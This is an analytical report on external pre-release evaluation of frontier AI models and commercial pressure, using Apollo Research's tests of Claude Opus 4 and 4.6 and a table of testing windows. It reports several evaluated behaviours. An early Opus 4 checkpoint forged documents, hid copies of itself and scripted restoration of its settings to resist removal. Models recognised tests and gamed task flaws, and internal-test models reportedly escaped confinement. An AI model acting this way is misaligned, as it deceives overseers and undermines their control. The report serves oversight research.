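# External evaluation and AI release decisions under commercial pressure

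## How outside tests enter a release decision

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models. Each company tests a new model before customers can use it. Most also give some outside organisations early access to the model or show them the company's own safety evidence. Outside tests sometimes reveal a problem close to the launch date. The company can then fix the problem, delay the launch or go ahead, and it has commercial reasons to launch soon. The effect of an outside test on that decision depends on the kind of test, how far the release has progressed, who weighs the result and the company's own rules for handling it.

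### What the tests measure and who runs them

An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety evidence. Its tests fall into three kinds, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) has a recent example of each.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests how well models can attack simulated computer networks. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a scenario where high scores might block its deployment and checked whether it deliberately gave wrong answers. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections around a model stop misuse. UK AISI's specialists tried to make GPT-5.5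 answer malicious hacking requests and found one attack pattern that worked across the requests OpenAI had supplied.

These results call for different responses. A high capability score raises the standard that the safeguards have to meet, though it is not a defect in itself. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that if a model lies or does things nobody assigned to it, filters on users' requests may not help much, and the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

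Government institutes, nonprofits and commercial firms all run outside tests. The main government bodies are UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI, which became CAISSI in 2026). Among the nonprofits, METR measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, and SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology. Firms such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs specialise in breaking safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier models, over 100 of them technical staff at UK AISI.

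Philanthropic funders and AI developers provide most of the money for outside testing. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline payment, and no payment depends on the result.

### Stages of release

Most launches happen in steps. The developer's staff use the model first, along with the AI agents that the company runs for its own research. A few partners may follow, then a wider group of vetted users, such as security professionals. At general release, any customer can use the model. Some developers then publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download and run it. A model can skip stages, and many commercial models stop at general release.

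Until the weights are public, the model runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can close an account, tighten a filter, swap in an older version or switch the model off. It cannot take back answers users have already received or undo damage an agent has already done. Internal use carries this risk too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models under internal test escaped their confinement and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Withdrawing a model also gets harder as access widens, because customers build products on it and notice when it goes away.

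Once people have copied a model's published weights, the developer cannot shut down or update those copies. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so testing the published version provides little evidence of what a determined user could turn it into.

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss, its open-weight model of 2025, to see how dangerous a malicious actor could make it in biology and hacking. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its methods and results instead. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the experiment. OpenAI then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. Outside evaluators seldom get such an itemised public response.

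### From a finding to a decision

Suppose that nine days before a planned launch, an evaluator finds a way around the filters that stop a model from helping with break-ins. The evaluator has signed a confidentiality agreement and has probably been testing a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in training, through the developer's programming interface. It repeats the attack to confirm that it works reliably, writes up the method and sends the report to the developer. The public may have to wait for the report because OpenAI's published contract terms, for example, require the company's written approval before an assessor publishes results on an unreleased model. OpenAI describes this as a check on confidentiality and accuracy.

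The developer's safety staff then decide what the finding means. The usual procedure has two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body. Staff first ask whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help towards a biological weapon. If it has, they apply safeguards, test them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the example, the model's hacking skill has already triggered the safeguards, and the new finding helps staff judge whether they are good enough. Staff try to reproduce the attack, estimate who could carry it out and what harm it would do, and look for a fix. Ideally, someone then tests the fix. NPR quotes Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describing testing, fixing and retesting as a cycle that precedes the decision.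 With nine days left, there may be time for only one round.

The executives therefore receive a summary that gives the finding, the proposed fix, the staff's estimate of the remaining risk, and the date. They have five options.

- They release the model unchanged, because they think the finding mistaken or the risk tolerable.
- They add safeguards, such as a filter against this attack or closer monitoring of accounts, and keep to the date.
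- They narrow access, so that only vetted users get the model or its hacking abilities.
- They delay the launch until staff have repaired the weakness and tested the repair.
- They withhold the model altogether.

Companies can combine these responses, and an outsider cannot always tell them apart. A delay with no new date, for example, looks much like withholding. Adding safeguards is often the least disruptive response because the company can keep its release date, but it helps only if the new safeguards work, and testing them takes some of the time saved by not delaying.

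The last step, in which a developer uses test findings to decide whether to release a model, is the hardest to see from outside. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer make a named senior employee accountable for reviewing findings, and that serious unresolved findings go to the board or, when other mechanisms fail, to a government body. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to judge whether a model is ready for the public.

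### Where commercial pressure can act

A model earns little until customers can use it, and a rival's launch may win those customers first. Investors expect growth, large customers plan around promised features, and once a company has announced a date, missing it becomes news. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that companies race each other to market and that safety measures have long been seen as a hindrance. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. In most cases, outsiders can document what a company did with a test but can only infer why.

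The path from test to decision has four points where such pressure could make a difference. One comes before any testing, when the developer settles who will test and what they may look at. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays, what becomes public and how people read the results. When OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let evaluators work inside the company, it said in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed, and it kept a say over team members in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

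Developers have ordinary reasons to limit an evaluation's scope, such as protecting trade secrets and security. But the evaluation produces no findings about hazards outside that scope, and an evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason not to press for a broader scope. Brundage and colleagues describe this as implicit pressure on evaluators. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has acknowledged, in a disclosure quoted by NPR, that access to unreleased models and free computing give it a similar incentive to keep relations cordial. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats.

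Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Short notice limits which tests they can run, as well as how many. In 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out three tiers of testing: automated tests that take a few days, tests with manual work that take one to two weeks, and intensive expert testing that can take several weeks. The institute planned to use the deeper tiers when the lighter ones turned up something worrying. If the model launches before the deeper tests are done, the worrying result remains preliminary and is easier to discount. Short notice need not reflect bad faith, since the version worth testing may exist only shortly before the launch.

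Commercial pressure can also affect how much weight a developer gives a finding. The developer has its own test results, knows its systems better than any outside evaluator and may be right that an attack is impractical, but it also loses money if the attack is serious. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of companies' responses and found no specific and proportionate documented response to 154 of 179 significant-risk findings. Companies may have acted on some of these without saying so.

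A release decision also depends on what rule, if any, sets out how the developer must respond to a finding. Developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards. These frameworks give developers discretion even over whether outsiders test at all. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's provide for external testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". Brundage and colleagues found that frameworks often set the level of unacceptable risk very high, and that the criteria for passing or failing a test are often implicit. Executives with a deadline can therefore interpret their own policy generously and release a model without violating the policy.

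Commercial pressure is harder to detect when it limits testing than when it affects how a company responds to the results. A narrow scope or a short testing window lowers the chance that anyone finds a problem, so the record may show a smooth launch with no adverse findings. If a company discounts a finding or reads its policy loosely, someone can still compare the written finding with what the company did. Any count of ignored findings therefore misses the problems that nobody had the time or permission to look for.

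### The case for releasing early and widely

A later release is not necessarily better. A more capable model can help people write software, do research or get advice that they could not otherwise afford, and a month's delay deprives them of that help for a month. If a model is good at finding security holes in software, the people who maintain that software have a particular reason to want it before an attacker gets something comparable.

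Developers also learn things from real use that they cannot learn in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that the most dangerous attack strategies may come to light only after deployment, when a much more varied set of adversaries attacks the system. If so, developers who delay release until testing is complete are waiting for results that tests before release cannot provide.

The competition argument is that a careful developer who waits loses customers, revenue and influence to a less careful one. Developers do differ in how careful they are. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues described Meta, Mistral and xAI as more variable than OpenAI and Anthropic in their dealings with outside assessors, and knew of no outside pre-release testing of Chinese models. The gap may have narrowed since then. In September 2026, executives of Meta and SpaceXAI joined OpenAI, Anthropic,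 Google and Nvidia in a voluntary White House pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

These arguments are good, but they support different conclusions. The argument about defenders mostly supports giving vetted users early access, which a company can do without a general release. Learning from use makes sense where the developer can correct a mistake, so that argument is much weaker for open weights, and weaker for any harm too large to accept as a way of learning. Every developer can make the competitive argument about every other, so each one's haste gives the others a reason to hurry. The competitive argument also leaves out the damage that one developer's failure could do to the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues point to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as a case where one operator's failure also set back safer competitors.

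### What a test can establish

A successful attack is more informative than a failed one. If an evaluator gets past a safeguard and can do it again, that version of the safeguard is breakable, while a failed attempt shows only that these people did not get past it with the time and computing they had. This is why UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. The tests of 2026 have the same difficulty in new forms.

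A test can miss some of what a model can do, a problem called incomplete elicitation. Results depend on the budget and on the harness, the software that gives a model tools and keeps track of its work. When UK AISI raised the budget in its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget the institute tried. OpenAI, which reports the figures in its playbook, says evaluators should call such a score a lower bound. An attacker with more money or better software may get further than the model did in the test.

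Models can also recognise when they are being tested. GPT-5.5 passed Apollo's test for deliberate underperformance, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is still evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but weaker evidence. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to test models that believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, agrees that it is hard to generalise results from one setting to another, but he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

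Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of human task that a model can complete with a given reliability, at about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in them, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A company may therefore have good reason to question an alarming result, but settling the question requires examining the individual runs, which again takes time.

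Finally, customers may not get the model that the evaluator tested, because developers keep training and adjusting a model after they hand over a checkpoint. Brundage and colleagues describe model updates during an evaluation, which invalidate the earlier results, and providers that swap in weaker versions without notice when their servers are overloaded. They add that outsiders have little means of checking for such changes. When a developer alters a model in response to one finding, the evaluator's other results also describe the older version until somebody reruns the tests.

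## One evaluator and two Claude releases

Apollo Research tested a version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it. Anthropic changed the model after those tests and launched it on 22 May 2025 without Apollo test results for the final version. Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic launched on 5 February 2026. Because the evaluator and the developer were the same in both cases, comparing the two releases makes it easier to see how timing and the tests themselves affected the outcomes.

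### An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4

Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developer or user does not want. According to the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own alignment assessment and gave it an early checkpoint. Files in one of Apollo's transcripts are dated late April 2025, about a month before the launch, but these dates are only weak evidence of when the tests took place because Apollo makes up plausible dates for its scenarios.

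Apollo used a set of tests it had published in December 2024. Each test puts the model in a simulated workplace where it finds information that makes deception useful. In one, the model finds information that a successor with a different aim is about to replace it, and it can copy files onto the successor's server. Another checks for deliberate underperformance, which Apollo later tested for in GPT-5.5, but in this version the model would lose some of its abilities if it scored high.

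Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* explains that how often a model schemes in these tests depends on its instructions. With a "strong goal nudge", the instructions name a goal, such as promoting renewable energy, and add that nothing else matters. Without the nudge, they only name the goal. In the test for deliberate underperformance, Apollo can leave out the goal as well, so any scheming must come from the model's training. Apollo regards only this version as a clean measure of a model's own inclinations.

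The system card describes Apollo's results without giving percentages. The early checkpoint engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception under questioning. In the most extreme transcript, the model worked for a fictional farming company that was about to drop its animal-welfare policy. It forged a binding legal commitment with the signatures of regulators and shareholders, drafted a false press release, hid copies of itself, and wrote scripts to restore its settings after its removal. The scripts contained errors, and Apollo thought such attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model could not cause a catastrophe by scheming. But the model deceived at such high rates that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

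Anthropic replied in the same document that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen in this checkpoint. It attributed most of the behaviour to early versions deferring far too readily to harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a customer's software gives the model. In Anthropic's own tests, such versions would plan terrorist attacks when told to. After several rounds of changes to the training, including restoring a relevant dataset they had accidentally left out, staff judged the problem largely fixed. Anthropic also thought Apollo's tests were somewhat artificial, with company names like "SocialMedia Co." and prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". It still called the increase in this behaviour over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

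Anthropic did not have results from the same tests on the final model. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, it believed the final model would behave roughly like other models already on the market.

Apollo ran the comparison after the launch, with Anthropic's permission. Across seven tests without the strong nudge, Apollo found that the released model schemed about half as often as the early checkpoint, a statistically significant drop. With the strong nudge, the rate did not change significantly. Even the lower rate was higher than that of any Claude Sonnet model Apollo had tested, so Anthropic's estimate was somewhat generous, at least compared with its earlier models.

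The pattern also doesn't fit Anthropic's explanation well. If deference to instructions caused most of the scheming and retraining fixed it, the larger improvement should have come where the instructions were strongest, but it came where they were weakest. There may be an innocent reason, since the retraining dealt with harmful instructions and an order to promote renewable energy is not harmful on its face. But the belief Anthropic relied on when it launched the model was at best partly right, and rerunning an existing set of tests before the launch would have revealed this.

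### Whether the advice changed the model

Anthropic never sold the checkpoint that Apollo had advised against. It launched a retrained model instead, so in a narrow sense it followed the advice on external deployment. Fortune (2025) and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) both reported that the advice concerned an early version, but Apollo later said that people had sometimes misunderstood the advice.

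It is much less clear that Apollo's finding caused the retraining. Anthropic had already noticed the behaviour, and a company that discovers it has left out a training dataset will normally put it back, whatever an outside evaluator thinks. Excessive obedience to harmful instructions is also bad for business, so Anthropic had both commercial and safety reasons to fix it. A record of when Anthropic found the missing dataset and when Apollo's report arrived would nearly settle the question. Apollo Research has since proposed that outsiders review training runs by examining sensitive internal records and publishing only their conclusion. Such a review could have checked what caused the behaviour and whether the retraining fixed it.

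The argument that Anthropic would have fixed faults anyway does not apply to every fault, because the company released a model with one it knew about. Its own tests found that once the model believed it had begun to copy itself out of the company's servers, it would generally continue. Ordinary training did little to discourage this. Staff added a specific remedy very late, and the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. Anthropic released it because the company expected its security to stop such an attempt and because the model rarely started one.

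Most plausibly, Anthropic would have fixed the obedience problem without Apollo, and Apollo's report confirmed that the problem was serious and made it public. Publication was not guaranteed at the time. Fortune noted that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticized for late or missing model cards, while on launch day Anthropic published its evaluator's advice against an early version.

Anthropic's safety framework also had no rule that applied to the advice. It required tests for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities, and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer used the results to set the level of safeguards. The framework did not name deception as a test area, and Anthropic described its alignment assessment as a pilot. Apollo Research did not know how Anthropic had trained the model or what protections it would add, and it remained unsure whether its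 advice had been right or too cautious. It later offered a narrower wording, which recommended finding the source of the scheming and doing more safety training before any deployment. A developer can act on that more easily than on a plain "do not deploy".

### Two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received an early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January, and the model was released publicly on Thursday 5 February. There were therefore at most eight working days between the second checkpoint and the release. The blogger miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that Apollo had less time than these dates suggest, but the post cites no source for this and is largely the work of Claude Opus 4.6 itself, with human spot checks.

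In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote for the system card, Apollo added that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

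Anthropic prefaced that summary by acknowledging that the work had not produced conclusive results, and said it remained interested in further testing with Apollo. It went ahead with the launch. The document's changelog, which runs to 6 March, lists corrected benchmark scores and a link to a later risk report, but no later result from Apollo.

Anthropic's disclosure has its own numbered section and is clearly worded, so the forum post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* is unfair to complain that Anthropic buried the episode as a procedural footnote when it should have been an alarm. Anthropic could have left out an engagement that produced nothing, and few readers would have known. The complaint is stronger when applied to the episode's consequences. In the document's abstract, Anthropic said that some kinds of misaligned behaviour had increased, though not enough to affect its decision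 to deploy, but did not mention that one of its outside evaluators had been unable to reach a judgement.

### Time, tests or access

Apollo's explanation gives some support to the view that the schedule kept it silent, since the experiments it needed would not fit in the time available. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that longer testing windows let evaluators design tests for a particular model, debug them and run them again, though they may also disrupt a release schedule. Anthropic disclosed that its own staff, also under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating that same model, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit this. Apollo and Anthropic did not say in their statement whether Apollo had asked for more time.

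Yet UK AISI reported results after only three working days with the model. It tested whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research and found no instances. It helped that the institute already had suitable tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes its method, which casts the model as a research assistant inside an AI company. The institute had already applied this method to other models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

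In UK AISI's scenarios, Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at telling evaluations from real use, but less likely to say that it was being evaluated. When shown two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it picked correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing. Yet it mentioned being in an evaluation in only 2.3% of interactions, against 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Apollo's scenarios prompted more comment, presumably because they differed from UK AISI's. UK AISI published its results with a warning that recognition complicated them. Apollo faced much the same difficulty but chose to publish no verdict, partly because the two organisations differed in how much doubt they were prepared to attach to a result.

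There is good evidence that Apollo's older tests were becoming less reliable. When Apollo compared the two versions of Opus 4 in 2025, a check it called superficial found that models recognised a test and acted on this in fewer than 1% of cases. By November of that year, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) had reported that an experimental model recognised tests in 20.6% of cases. Marius Hobbhahn is Apollo's chief executive, so the company knew months before Opus 4.6 that it would need new methods.

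More time might still have helped. Apollo asked for further experiments, so it presumably thought some might work. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes an experiment that did work. Working with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of a model called o3. Removing passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A model's recognition that it is being tested can therefore distort a result a good deal, and an evaluator can sometimes measure the distortion.

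Doing so takes more access than a customer has by sending requests and reading answers. Anthropic used a comparable tool on Opus 4.6 to suppress the model's internal signals of being in a test, then checked whether its behaviour got worse. It concluded that recognising tests might be modestly reducing concerning behaviour, but that a less suspicious Opus 4.6 would still behave substantially better than Opus 4.1. In their May 2026 paper, Apollo and its co-authors ask developers to give outside evaluators the same tools as internal ones. Apollo has an interest in getting this access, but the o3 figures support the request fairly well.

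So the two readings of Opus 4.6 overlap. The existing tests had lost much of their value, and the schedule left no time to build replacements, which might also have needed deeper access. Starting earlier, with the tools that Anthropic's own staff had, might have made a big difference, but an extra week with the same tests probably wouldn't have.

The two releases also show a trade-off in when to involve an evaluator. Apollo saw Opus 4 early enough for Anthropic to retrain it, but its results therefore described an earlier version than the one released. Apollo started testing Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before launch, so it would have had little time to get even a serious fault fixed. Testing early and then retesting the release candidate would solve both problems, but would require a second testing window. Hobbhahn goes further, telling Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep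 up* (2026) that external deployment is no longer the important barrier for harm. Apollo's advice on Opus 4 had already covered internal use.

### When an evaluator cannot reach a view

A test provides evidence when trustworthy and untrustworthy models are likely to get different results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trustworthy model passes 95% of the time and a deceptive one 20%. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is trustworthy by 4.75. If the deceptive model recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, the multiplier falls to about 1.06, so a pass is almost no evidence of trustworthiness. Apollo described roughly this situation. The model should not be considered more trustworthy because Apollo found no egregious misalignment, or less trustworthy because Apollo declined to give a verdict.

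However, the reason for the refusal should reduce confidence in the remaining evidence, because if Opus 4.6 recognised Apollo's scenarios, it may have recognised some of Anthropic's too. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) similarly argues that Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios without analysing in enough depth whether the model recognised them. METR was also uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from such an assessment.

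METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe through the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on 10 February, five days after the launch, and METR's review came later. Part of METR's confidence therefore came from evidence that was only available after the release and could not have justified the decision to release.

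Opus 4.6 lacked an outside assessment when Anthropic's internal evidence about the model was getting weaker. Its benchmark results no longer allowed the company to rule out easily that it could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic relied instead on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch worrying new capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments are particularly valuable for models approaching a dangerous-capability threshold, as Opus 4.6 was. This weakens the obvious defence of Anthropic, which is that outside assessments complement a developer's internal safety work and do not replace it, as the Forum also holds.

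The burden of proof should therefore lie with the developer, which chooses the launch date, the checkpoint and the depth of access, and earns the revenue. If an evaluator's silence counted as a pass, a developer could improve its record by giving evaluators less time. If the burden lay with the evaluator, Apollo would also have to show danger using tests it had just found uninformative.

A serious objection is that a strict burden of proof would stop every release, because nobody can currently prove that a frontier model does not scheme. An understaffed evaluator could also block a launch, and developers would respond by choosing undemanding evaluators or inviting none. A missing assessment should therefore not automatically block a launch. The developer should have to show that its case holds without the assessment, and delay the launch if it does not. It should also have to make some allowance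 for the added doubt, such as closer monitoring, a period of access for vetted users only, or a published date for finishing the assessment after launch. Apollo Research and its co-authors note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for something like this when it requires safety margins for the limits and uncertainties of a risk assessment.

By that standard the release of Opus 4.6 was defensible. Anthropic could still withdraw or restrict the model, UK AISI had found no sabotage, and METR later agreed about the level of risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thought at the time that the release was correct but that the process behind it was on course to fail with a more capable model. The release was weakest in its handling of Apollo's unfinished assessment. Anthropic expressed interest in more testing but set no date for it in the system card, so the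 missing assessment had no visible effect on the terms of the launch or on what followed. The same handling would be much harder to defend for a model with published weights, or for one much more capable than its predecessor.

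## How many days evaluators had before launch

When developers or evaluators have published how long an outside test lasted, it was most often about a week, so Apollo's short time with Claude Opus 4.6 was not unusual. The European Union's code of practice and a standard written by evaluators both call for at least 20 business days, or four weeks. Part of the gap may exist because longer testing costs the developer money while much of the benefit goes to other people.

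### The published windows

Some of the figures in the table below come from the organisations involved. METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It also reported getting an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release and access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. Anthropic (2026) gives two testing windows in the system card for Opus 4.6. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that UK AISI did not get to test one model before its release.

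The other figures come from miclchen's largely machine-generated compilation, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. Its entries for GPT-4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.6 match what METR and Anthropic published. It seems to misattribute a sentence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that appears in Charnock and colleagues, so the rows that have no other source are a little less reliable. The weekday column doesn't exclude public holidays.

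| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Published window | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 | miclchen, quoting METR |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11–15 | miclchen, quoting both |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before launch, three weeks of work | 15–20 | METR; miclchen |
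| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days, or "less than a week" | 5 or fewer | miclchen; Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | METR | "Two weeks" (4 to 14 November) | 9 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | miclchen, quoting Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 | Anthropic |
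| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | miclchen, quoting OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's report: 26 June 2026 | METR | Not stated | – | METR (2026) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AISI | None | 0 | Ticong |

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days in 2024 to three weeks or more for GPT-5, then fell to about two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a smaller update. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models shows no such growth. These are too few cases to establish a trend for either company, let alone the industry.

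### What the table leaves out

Evaluators can have much less usable testing time than the length of a testing window suggests. For example, METR records in its log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it received an early checkpoint on 4 November and a second one on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was final, but the next day it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Except where the published report refers to an early checkpoint, its results date from after the bug warning, so METR produced most of its published results near the end of its "two weeks".

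Evaluations of the same length can also differ in staffing and access. UK AISI has a large technical staff and could perhaps do more in three days than a small nonprofit could in two weeks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, the model's raw written reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness. METR's report describes this access but not how long it lasted.

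The length of many testing windows never becomes public. UK AISI and US AISI, the British and American government institutes, wrote only that they had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 during a "limited period" of access. Anthropic's summaries of METR's tests on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 give METR's conclusion but not the duration. METR's own list of model reports, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, includes a September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5 but none on GPT-6 Astra.

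It is hard to say which way this selective reporting biases the table, because developers have a reason to publicise long windows and evaluators who felt rushed have a reason to publicise short ones. OpenAI's right of approval limits evaluators' freedom to do so. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI reviewed its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on confidential information.

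### Press accounts of compressed testing at OpenAI

In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. In 2024, the blog AI Lab Watch looked for recent cases of developers giving outside evaluators early access to a model and found only one. In that case, Google DeepMind did not let the evaluator retrain the model or remove its safety training. Newspapers have reported how long evaluators had in some cases where the companies did not publish it.

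OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that members of the company's safety staff had felt pressure to rush their tests for catastrophic risks, which they fit into one week to meet the launch date. The newspaper's sources said that before the tests began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

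This account is compatible with GPT-4o's system card, quoted by miclchen, which describes outside testing from early March, some ten weeks before the launch. The system card refers to red-teamers, individual experts who try to provoke harmful behaviour, while the one week was for the catastrophic-risk tests. AI Lab Watch estimates that red-teamers spend about ten hours each on a model, while an evaluation organisation runs standard tests that took it around 10,000 hours to develop.

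In April 2025, a few days before the launch of o3, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for tests that had once taken months. Some o3 testers had less than a week. A person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

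METR had more than a week to test o3 by either published figure, and longer than it had for GPT-4.5. The newspaper's account is therefore not true of every evaluator, but it may well be true of others. OpenAI's reply about efficiency is partly convincing, since automated tests take less time than they did in 2023. But it does not address the remark about GPT-4, which concerned problems that testers found by spending a long time with the model.

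### The standard of 20 business days

The EU's July 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, published the same year, says more cautiously that this much time is "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems".

Only METR's access to GPT-5 may have reached the recommended minimum. Twenty weekdays passed between the first checkpoint and the launch, but METR actively worked for three weeks and may have lost access before the release. The next longest access period, for o3, was between 11 and 15 weekdays. UK AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the minimum. A short window does not always depart from the standard, because o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and o3 launched before the code, and an update such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max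 might not count as substantially novel under AEF-1.

Four weeks is also long compared with the time between model releases. After the release of Opus 4.6, thezvi put the gap between Anthropic's models at a month or two, and complained that giving outside testers only days was not enough. A four-week window would take up between half and nearly all of that gap. Charnock and colleagues add that the model may change a good deal during those four weeks, so the standard works best if the developer freezes the model early or allows a second, shorter round of testing.

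### What more time buys

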